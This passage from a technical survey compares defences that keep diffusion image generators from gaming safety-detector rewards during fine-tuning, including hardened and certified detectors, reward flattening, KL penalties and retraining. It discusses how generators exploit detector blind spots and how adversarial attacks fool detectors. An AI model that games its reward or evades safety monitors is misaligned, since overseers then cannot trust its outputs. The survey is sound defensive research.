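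The gain in robustness was larger. Under PGD attack, 92.6% of PerspectiveVision's correct classifications stayed correct on the held-out images, and 88.6% did on an external set of generated images. This is surprising because the model was trained with ordinary fine-tuning, without adversarial examples. Qu and colleagues attribute the robustness to the variety of generated images in the training data.

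Alternatively, the attacks may have worked badly. Fine-tuning can make a model so confident that its gradients become tiny, and an attack that follows those gradients gets stuck even though the model isn't robust. Croce and colleagues checked for this in their similarity tests by using an attack that needs no gradients and by confirming that large enough changes reduced accuracy to zero. The published results for PerspectiveVision cover four kinds of change at one size, so its robustness is promising but less certain than it appears from the percentages.

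### What hardening gains and costs

Croce and colleagues built a simple safety detector from their hardened CLIP. It compares each image with 500 labelled pictures from each class and gives it the class of the most similar one. They then attacked the detector, changing each colour value by up to about 0.03, three times the limit in *UnsafeBench*. The attack used the network's gradients but had no access to the labelled pictures. They also attacked a detector from LAION, the organisation behind several large image collections. That detector is a small classifier on top of CLIP, trained on 240,000 examples.

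| Correct verdicts | Safe, unaltered | Unsafe, unaltered | Safe, attacked | Unsafe, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Hardened CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION detector and hardened CLIP | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

The column for unsafe images under attack matters most for a safety reward, because the generator gains when an unsafe image passes but not when a safe one fails. Hardening raised that figure from 4.2% to 82.8%. But when the researchers also gave the attack access to LAION's final classifier, accuracy on unsafe images fell to zero.

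Hardening also made the detector less accurate on ordinary images. False alarms rose from 4.6% to 7.8% of safe images, and the miss rate more than doubled, from 0.6% to 1.6%. A generator can benefit from those extra misses without any manipulation. Combining the hardened detector with LAION's lowered the miss rate to 0.2% but raised false alarms to 10.4%, as would be expected if an image were flagged whenever either detector flagged it.

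How much accuracy a detector loses on unaltered images depends on how it was hardened. In a version of the test with a third, borderline class, ordinary CLIP correctly classified 91.6% of unaltered unsafe images, and the version hardened with FARE 92.2%. A version hardened with ImageNet's labels classified only 79.0% correctly, perhaps because training on those labels moved its embeddings further from the original ones. All these figures come from a dataset with separate classes for neutral and pornographic pictures, so they show little about violence, hate symbols or painted nudity.

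A developer can also add manipulated images to the training data once, without repeating the search as the detector changes. Muneer and Woo (2025), in *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web*, did this with a detector that takes the prompt and the image together as input. Their million training pairs included 20,000 with text or images altered using the MMA-Diffusion attack, which succeeded 84.9% of the time against Q16 and 3.8% against the new detector. On ordinary prompts written by people, the new detector was 92.3% accurate, compared with 88.7% for a fine-tuned Q16.

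The low success rate mainly shows that the detector learned to resist an attack it had trained on. It is weaker evidence about changes that a generator might discover for itself. Using a detector that reads the prompt as a reward could also cause problems. If an unsafe prompt alone makes the detector flag every image, the generator can learn little from a GRPO group.

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) presents a detector that works while the image is still forming and tests it on prompts rewritten to get around safety measures. A detector can do well on such prompts and still be easy to fool with small changes to the pixels.

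### Flattening the reward without retraining the detector

In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR, Kim and Sim (2026) argue that adversarial training is impractical for models of human preference because it would take a larger model and more labelled data. Their method leaves the reward model as it is and changes the gradient that the generator follows.

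The idea is that an undeserved reward is often fragile. If a picture scores well only because of a faint pattern, a small disturbance should lower its score sharply. If it scores well because of what it shows, the same disturbance should matter less. Kim and Sim therefore replace each image's reward with the lowest reward in its immediate neighbourhood, which they estimate with one gradient step:

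$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} r(x+\delta)\;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x r(x)\rVert}\right)$$

In each update, the program generates an image and calculates which small shifts to the pixels and to the generator's weights would lower the reward fastest. It temporarily applies both shifts, computes a new gradient from there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This trains the generator to produce images whose scores stay high under small changes to the picture or to the generator itself.

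In one training run with a version of DRaFT, Kim and Sim measured how sharply the reward fell under such disturbances. As this sharpness rose, two preference scores not used in training tended to fall (correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward). Sharpness may be a useful warning sign, but these correlations don't show that it caused the decline, because several things change together over a training run.

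They then added the method to four ways of training by backpropagation, always with the preference model HPSv2 as the reward. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with each score shown before and after adding the method:

| Training | HPSv2 (the reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original generator | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT variant | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
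| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

(The last two ImageReward scores come from the paper's component-by-component comparison. Its main table gives 0.903 for ReFL and 1.452 for DRTune, but the accompanying text agrees with the lower figure for DRTune.)

Both unseen scores rose in every case. AlignProp showed the clearest sign of gaming, since on its own it raised HPSv2 but lowered PickScore below the original generator's. With the flattened reward, its PickScore rose well above the original generator's. The other three methods had already improved every score on these prompts, so there was little visible gaming to correct.

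HPSv2 also rose each time, whereas the KL penalties discussed earlier usually slowed the rise of the main reward. This is an advantage, but it makes it harder to tell why the other scores improved. AlignProp gained only 1.4 points of HPSv2 without the method and 8.5 with it, so the other scores could have improved partly because training was more effective, not just because there was less gaming. Comparing the generators at equal HPSv2 scores would help separate the two effects.

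The benefit was small on a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3. ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37, and the flattened reward raised it to 22.41. The two halves of the method also did not always help when used alone. With DRTune, shifting only the image or only the weights lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83. Seventeen people also compared pictures, but Kim and Sim describe that study as too small for firm conclusions.

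The best setting for $\rho$, the size of the image shift, was 0.01, which the published formula treats as the total distance moved. Spread over the 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 picture, that is about 0.00001 each, roughly 350 times less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The program may scale the shift differently, but if it doesn't, the image half of the method protects only against rewards that are extremely sensitive to tiny changes.

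Kim and Sim report no running times. Shifting the image alone should add fairly little computation, because it needs one more pass through the reward model. Shifting the weights means repeating the trainable part of image generation and its gradient computation, so the full method probably needs about twice as much gradient work per update.

None of these experiments used a safety reward, and a safety detector's mistakes may persist when the image changes slightly. Suppose a detector gives a painted nude a safety score of 0.95 and every slightly altered version at least 0.94. The flattened reward is still 0.94, so fine-tuning would encourage the painting almost as strongly as before. The method would be more useful against a picture whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.20 when its pixels change slightly. Like any training by backpropagation, it also needs a graded score, and Kim and Sim leave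 extending it to policy gradients for future work.

### Certificates from noisy copies

All of these defences were tested against particular attacks, and a better attack may still succeed. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every change up to a certain size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, proved the first tight version of this guarantee for Euclidean distance. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large.

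The procedure makes many copies of an image and adds fresh random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The detector classifies all the copies, and the majority verdict becomes the answer. If a noisy copy gets the majority verdict with probability $p$, no change smaller than the certified radius can reverse it:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

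Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two very similar images are largely indistinguishable, so the detector's vote shares for the two sets can't differ much. After a change of distance $d$, the original majority's share is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, and this bound reaches one half when $d$ equals $R$.

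With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and $p$ at 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The developer has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies, and must use a cautious lower estimate to keep the guarantee honest. If every copy gets the same verdict and the developer accepts a 1% risk that the estimate is too high, the radius depends on the number of copies like this:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower estimate of $p$ | Certified radius, $\sigma = 0.5$ |
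| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.9954 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.99954 | 1.66 |

Using a hundred times as many copies only doubles the radius. More noise would also increase it, if the detector could still recognise the pictures. But at $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise in each colour value is already half the full range from dark to bright, which could hide a small hate symbol.

### How far a radius of 1.16 reaches

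The certificate covers only some of the changes that are invisible to people. Adding 0.1 to every value of a 512 by 512 colour image might make it look only a little brighter, but the distance from the original is $0.1\times\sqrt{786{,}432}$, or about 89, which is 76 times the certified radius. Changing every value by a single brightness step, which nobody would notice, gives a distance of 3.5, and turning one black pixel white gives 1.73. Both distances are also larger than the certified radius.

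Many detectors shrink a picture before classifying it, which reduces these distances. At 224 by 224 pixels, the change of 0.1 gives a distance of 39 and the single brightness step gives 1.5, both still outside the radius. If a generator composes a different scene, or renders the same scene as an oil painting, the new image is much further from the original.

Other certificates cover larger changes than faint noise, but each covers only one specific kind. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) does this for gamma correction, which brightens or darkens a picture along a fixed curve. Gamma correction can alter every pixel considerably, but a proof can cover a whole range of corrections because a single number describes each one. No such number describes all the ways to pose a figure or paint a scene.

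A certified verdict can also be wrong. If the detector passes 99% of the noisy copies of a painted nude, the mistaken "safe" verdict gets a radius of 1.16, the same as a correct verdict with the same pass rate. The certificate then guarantees that every picture within that distance of the painting will pass too.

### Certified safety detectors

Making a detector provably robust can make it much less accurate. Croce and colleagues tested LipSim, an image-similarity network designed to have certified robustness. In the three-class test, detectors based on LipSim recognised only 62% to 66% of the unaltered unsafe images, compared with 92% for ordinary CLIP. Under attack, the LipSim detectors' rate fell to about 26%. The attack didn't break any guarantee, because it could make larger changes than a certificate would cover. Croce and colleagues suggest that LipSim's simpler design may explain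 part of its low accuracy.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier that reads text and images together. It focuses on memes whose words and picture are harmless separately but hateful in combination. The certificate covers attacks that make small changes to the picture and add words to the text at the same time. A denoiser cleans each noisy copy of the picture before the classifier processes it.

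On about 100 memes, smoothing the image alone gave an average radius of 3.99. This is much larger than 1.16 mainly because the filter doesn't use a majority vote. It counts a meme as unsafe when the estimated share of "unsafe" verdicts exceeds a very low threshold $\tau$ of 0.000046, and the radius becomes

$$R = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

where $p$ is now the probability of an "unsafe" verdict on a noisy copy. At the larger of the two noise levels tested, $\sigma = 1$, the threshold by itself contributes 3.91. Most of the radius therefore comes from the threshold, not from strong agreement among the copies.

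Such a one-sided guarantee could be useful in a safety reward, because it means a faint change to an image can't turn a certified "unsafe" verdict into a pass. But the same threshold would also mark a harmless picture as unsafe if the classifier flagged more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. In fine-tuning, that could push the generator away from a lot of safe content.

The guarantee weakened quickly when the text could change as well. With three added tokens (words or pieces of words) and an image change of distance 0.5, the filter's verdict was certified correct for 38% of the memes at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 36% at $\sigma = 1$. Delattre and colleagues also report that smoothing makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs, mostly because of the noise in the text. A reward based only on the picture would avoid that part of the drop in accuracy.

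They tested their system as a filter, and it would be hard to use as a reward because it is slow. Certifying one image with 10,000 copies took about 156 seconds on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. At that speed, one DDPO batch of 256 images would take 11 hours. A developer who wanted only a steadier reward could average 100 copies instead and score the batch in about seven minutes, but the certified radius would be smaller or there would be none. A lighter detector would be faster, but it would still have to classify 100 copies of every image.

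## What do the defences cost, and how do they combine?

In a policy-gradient run of 1,000 updates, each with 32 prompts and 16 images per prompt, the detector scores 512,000 images. A second detector adds another 512,000 evaluations, while a smoothed detector that scores 100 noisy copies of each image needs 51.2 million. If people review 1% of the images, they supply 5,120 labels.

### From evaluations to hours

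Two papers report how long safety detectors take per image. *KidsNanny* timed them on one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, processing one image at a time. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) averaged the time over 1,000 images. The paper's own detector, also called SafeVision, is a vision-language model, which reads an image and answers in text. It can return only a label or add an explanation.

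| Detector | Seconds per image | Hours for 512,000 images | Hours with 100 noisy copies each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam-ViT, a small nudity classifier | 0.007 | 1 | 102 |
| NudeNet | 0.035 | 5 | 498 |
| SafeVision, label only | 0.065 | 9 | 924 |
| SafeVision, with explanation | 0.313 | 45 | 4,450 |
| Q16 | 0.562 | 80 | 7,990 |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 1.136 | 162 | 16,200 |
| LLaVA-Guard, 7 billion parameters | 4.138 | 589 | 58,900 |

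The times in the table are hours on a single processor, and scoring images in large batches should shorten them. The last figure comes to nearly seven years, so smoothing is practical only with the smallest detectors or on a sample of the images.

Running times depend heavily on the set-up. The two papers report similar times for NudeNet (0.035 and 0.034 seconds), but Xu and colleagues needed only 2.2 seconds for a version of LLaVA-Guard with 34 billion parameters, about half what the much smaller version took in *KidsNanny*. Q16's 0.562 seconds also looks too long, and much of it is probably avoidable overhead. Xue and colleagues describe Q16 as a lightweight companion to NudeNet, and LAION's detector, which also runs on CLIP, took 0.096 seconds.

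Hosted models are slower per image. *ReVision* (2026), a method that edits unsafe parts out of finished pictures, reports median times of 7.2 seconds for Gemini-3.5-Flash and 8.2 for GPT-4o, mostly for the round trip to the provider. Sending 64 requests in parallel would cut Gemini's 1,024 hours to 16, if the provider allowed it. An open model on the developer's own hardware was about five times faster but much less accurate. Hosted models may also refuse to answer. In *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026), GPT-4o refused to score some unsafe images, and the researchers counted every refusal as unsafe. In a training reward, that rule would mark a safe image as unsafe whenever the model refused to score it.

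Whether these hours matter depends on how long the rest of the run takes. Han and Li's 60 epochs, with batches of 32 images, took 12 GPU-hours on older V100 processors. If each epoch was a single batch, generation and training together took about 22 seconds per image, and 512,000 images would take 3,200 GPU-hours. Using 10 denoising steps instead of their 50 would cut this to roughly 640. Over this rough range of 640 to 3,200 GPU-hours, NudeNet adds less than 1% to the run, and LLaVA-Guard adds between 18% and 92%.

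The KL penalty takes more computation than a small detector does. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, each denoising step needs one forward pass to generate and the equivalent of three to train. The reference model adds one more, which lengthens the run by a quarter, or 160 to 800 GPU-hours on the same range. Mao and colleagues, who used eight H100s, trained on only two of every ten steps. The reference model would add about an eighth to a run like that.

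Memory is less of a problem. LoRA training needs no second copy of the generator. Without LoRA, a frozen copy of a 2-billion-parameter generator takes about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter judge.

At 10 seconds per image, the 5,120 human labels take about 14 hours of reviewer time, or 43 hours if three reviewers label each image. This is much less than the computing time, though the run may have to pause while reviewers work.

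### False alarms on pictures of people

*KidsNanny* publishes enough to work out how often each detector flags safe images by mistake. The test used the sexual category of *UnsafeBench*, with 683 unsafe images and 371 safe ones:

| Detector | Unsafe images missed | Safe images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FalconsAI | 59% | 7% |
| Adam-ViT | 32% | 29% |
| Freepik | 24% | 21% |
| NudeNet | 22% | 51% |
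| LLaVA-Guard | 17% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 6% | About 90% |

ShieldGemma-2's false-alarm rate is approximate because its published figures don't quite agree with each other. The company behind a competing product ran this test, with every detector on its default settings, and the safe images were hard to classify. Still, the same detectors wrongly flagged only about 1% of 11,685 pictures that contained no people, so the false alarms fall mostly on pictures of people. A generator trained on these scores would learn to avoid some harmless pictures of people.

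GRPO can give an isolated false alarm a large influence on training. If a prompt asks for swimmers at a pool and the detector wrongly flags one of 16 images, that image gets an advantage of −3.9, because the group's standard deviation is so small. If the detector flags eight, each gets −1, so training pushes almost four times as hard against the single flagged image. Skipping the division by the standard deviation removes this amplification.

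A judge that reads a written policy can apply exceptions that a list of body parts can't express. *FlowGuard* (2026) includes a policy that forbids explicit nudity but permits non-explicit medical, educational and artistic images. This policy clearly permits a clothed patient or a draped statue, but it's unclear whether it permits a surgical photograph or a Renaissance nude, because both are literally explicit. A developer who wants the generator to keep making such images has to say so in the policy, then test the judge on examples.

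Sending only doubtful images to a slower judge should limit the added computation, but it removed few false alarms in the one measured example. The second stage of *KidsNanny* reads any text in the picture and passes it, with a list of detected objects, to a language model. This cut false alarms from 133 to 123. The language model does not receive the image itself, so a judge that does might correct more of them.

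### What standard quality measures miss

Fine-tuning for safety can also make a generator worse at following harmless prompts. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the two usual measures, FID and CLIPScore, hide much of this loss. FID doesn't use the prompts, and CLIPScore measures only the overall match between prompt and image, so a picture with two vases instead of three, or a beak of the wrong colour, can still score well.

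They therefore tested safety-trained generators with TIFA, which breaks each prompt into questions about the picture. Each generator made one image for each of 4,081 prompts, and a vision-language model answered 25,829 questions about objects, colours, counts, materials, activities and positions. They also used four of the tests in GenEval. These are some of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, where only a lower FID is better:

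| Generator | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | GenEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| STEREO | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| SAGE, their own method | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 |

DES is the clearest case. Its FID improved and its CLIPScore fell by only one point, but its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points. TIFA fell by 13 points on questions about food, although CLIPScore was about the same for food as for other subjects. The loss was larger on long prompts. On 100 prompts averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge, the original generator scored 56.1 and DES scored 44.5.

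The evidence is stronger against FID than against CLIPScore. Average CLIPScore ranks the ten generators in the full comparison in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie, but it doesn't show how large the loss is or which subjects it affects. The detailed tests don't fully agree with each other, since STEREO scores higher than AdvUnlearn on TIFA but lower on GenEval.

To explain the damage, Yousaf and colleagues looked at the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into embeddings. They measured the spread of $B$ harmless prompts as

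$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i - \bar z\rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ is one prompt's embedding and $\bar z$ the average. DES shrank the spread to 80% of its original value, and to 68% for food. Prompts that had been far apart ended up closer together, which could make it harder for the generator to tell them apart. Across DES's categories, less spread went with larger TIFA losses (a correlation of −0.86). SAGE adds two terms to DES's training loss, one against shrinking the spread and one that keeps neighbouring prompts similar. This recovered most of the TIFA score, while the average success rate of attempts to elicit unsafe images rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. That supports the explanation, although the correlation alone wouldn't prove it.

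None of these generators learned from a detector's score, and most of the methods edit the text encoder, so the numbers don't transfer directly to safety rewards. But other kinds of methods can also lower TIFA. *AlignGuard*, which trains on pairs of images, lowered it from 79.1 to 75.9 on Stable Diffusion 2.1. For a real safety reward, only the coarse measures, FID and CLIP score, are available. Han and Li report that FID rose from 19.59 to 26.73 on everyday captions and CLIP score fell from 31.33 to 30.53. Their CLIP scale differs from the one in the table, where falls of half a point to one point accompanied TIFA losses of 1.5 to 4.7. Their generator may well have lost a few TIFA points too, but nobody has measured it.

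In their tests, the generator still drew recognisable celebrities 90.7% of the time, the second-best result among the methods compared, so it had kept its ability to draw particular people. But some harmless prompts produced degraded pictures, and Han and Li note that reinforcement learning can push a generator towards a cartoon-like style.

With one image per prompt, TIFA also can't detect a generator that draws the same nurse in the same pose every time. A developer needs several images per prompt to measure diversity, and a separate set of harmless prompts close to the safety boundary, such as prompts for anatomy drawings, classical sculpture and beach scenes. Low flag rates can also come from collapsed images, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* warns readers to check its lowest rates for signs of this.

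### The four designs compared

| Design | Failures it addresses | What it needs | Main cost | Where the evidence comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several detectors | Existing and induced misses that at least one detector catches | Detectors with different training data that cover the same harm | More false alarms | Text and image-quality rewards, and one test that erased teddy bears |
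| KL penalty | Induced misses and degenerate images | A reference model and a well-chosen strength | Slower learning, and a pull back towards unsafe images | Other image rewards and text |
| Adversarial retraining | Existing and induced misses, once someone finds them | Independent labels throughout the run | Human review, delay and the handling of harmful images | Image-preference, text and music rewards |
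| Hardened or certified detector | Induced misses that depend on faint patterns | Special training, or many noisy copies | Lower accuracy on ordinary images, and computation if certified | Safety detectors used as filters, and fine-tuning on a preference reward |

Mao and colleagues come closest to testing several designs side by side. They compared a KL penalty, a retrained reward and a combined reward for preference and text accuracy. The retrained reward produced the highest PickScore and the combined reward the lowest, at 21.60, slightly below the original generator's. But PickScore was also part of the training reward, so the comparison favours whichever method restrains training least. It shows how much reward was lost with each method, but provides little evidence of how much gaming each one prevented. They also never combined a retrained reward with a KL penalty.

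### Which pairs complement each other

No published experiment compares combinations of these designs on a safety reward, so any claim below without a cited result is an inference from how each design works.

Several detectors and a KL penalty work well together because they fail in different cases. The penalty keeps the ratio of missed unsafe images to safe images where it was before fine-tuning, and a second detector can catch some of those misses. All the detectors may misjudge an unfamiliar kind of image, but the penalty limits such images whatever they show. In the running example, one detector with a pass-or-fail reward and $\beta$ at 0.25 left 14.8% of the output unsafe. If a second detector catches 43% of the first one's misses, as a correlation of 0.53 implies, the unsafe share falls to 10.2% at the same $\beta$. This calculation assumes an ideal generator and ignores false alarms.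 The only direct evidence for the combination comes from text, where Coste and colleagues needed a much weaker penalty with an ensemble than with a single reward model.

Retraining also complements the penalty, because it can remove existing misses that every detector shares, which the penalty would preserve. The penalty slows the appearance of new kinds of unsafe image, which gives reviewers time to find them. A frozen reference model works better for this combination than one the program keeps updating, because an updated reference can incorporate an evasion before anyone has labelled it.

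Retraining and an ensemble can undermine each other. If the developer retrains every detector on the same confirmed misses, the detectors become more alike, and the ensemble loses some of the variety that made it useful. To limit this, the developer can divide the misses among the detectors or keep one detector out of both the reward and the retraining. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* added outside judges for a similar reason, because it also used NudeNet to guide the generator.

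Other pairs of defences mostly duplicate protection. *GARDO*'s selective penalty and a worst-case ensemble both rely on disagreement between detectors, so an image that fools every detector escapes both. A KL penalty, a reward for matching a caption and a realism discriminator all discourage noise and grey rectangles, so a developer who already uses one gains less from adding another. Hardening a detector and flattening its reward both work against faint patterns, and neither is likely to help much under policy gradients.

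Combining detectors that only look diverse is also wasteful. The common pair of Q16 and NudeNet amounts to one detector for most harms. *InGuard* (2026) points out that the two have different target labels, and Xu and colleagues show how large the gaps are. On test sets devoted to single harms, NudeNet's accuracy was 0.44 for sexual images and zero for weapons and violence, while Q16 scored 0.07 for sexual images, 0.67 for weapons and 0.64 for violence.

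Using two detectors for each of these harms takes more planning but needn't take much computing time. Based on published times, SafeVision in its label-only mode, NudeNet, a violence detector and a weapons detector would together take about 27 hours to process 512,000 images. But SafeVision may miss some of the same images as other vision-language models, because its main training set kept a harmful image only if four such models all agreed that it belonged to the category.

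### Starting with diverse detectors and a small penalty

A developer could reasonably start with diverse detectors and a small KL penalty, which run automatically and together address all three failures to some degree. It makes sense to add retraining only where independent labels are available, because retraining with a judge that shares the detectors' mistakes would reinforce those mistakes.

A small penalty gave no protection in the aesthetic experiment by Deng and colleagues, and with graded scores it made the running example less safe. It is therefore reasonable only with a pass-or-fail reward or suitably capped scores. The developer also has to set its strength by checking the images that pass rather than counting the flagged ones.

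The order should change in some cases. If the developer trains by backpropagation, the starting set should include a hardened detector, because the generator is trained on the detector's gradient from the first update. If only one usable detector exists for a harm, as may be true of certain hate symbols, the developer can't add a second, so labels have to come first. If many of the original generator's images that pass the detectors are already unsafe, neither starting defence will do much about the unsafe images that all the detectors miss.

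That last case is a reason to use some of the labels before training begins. With half of the 5,120, reviewers could label 2,560 passing images from the original generator. At the running example's rate of 12.5%, they would find 320 existing misses, which the developer could use to improve a detector without any adversarial loop. The other half would be enough for ten checks during the run, with 256 passing images in each. If a check found nothing unsafe, the true share of unsafe images among those passing would probably be below about 1.2%. If it found several unsafe images of a kind the original generator hardly ever made, it would be time to pause and start retraining.
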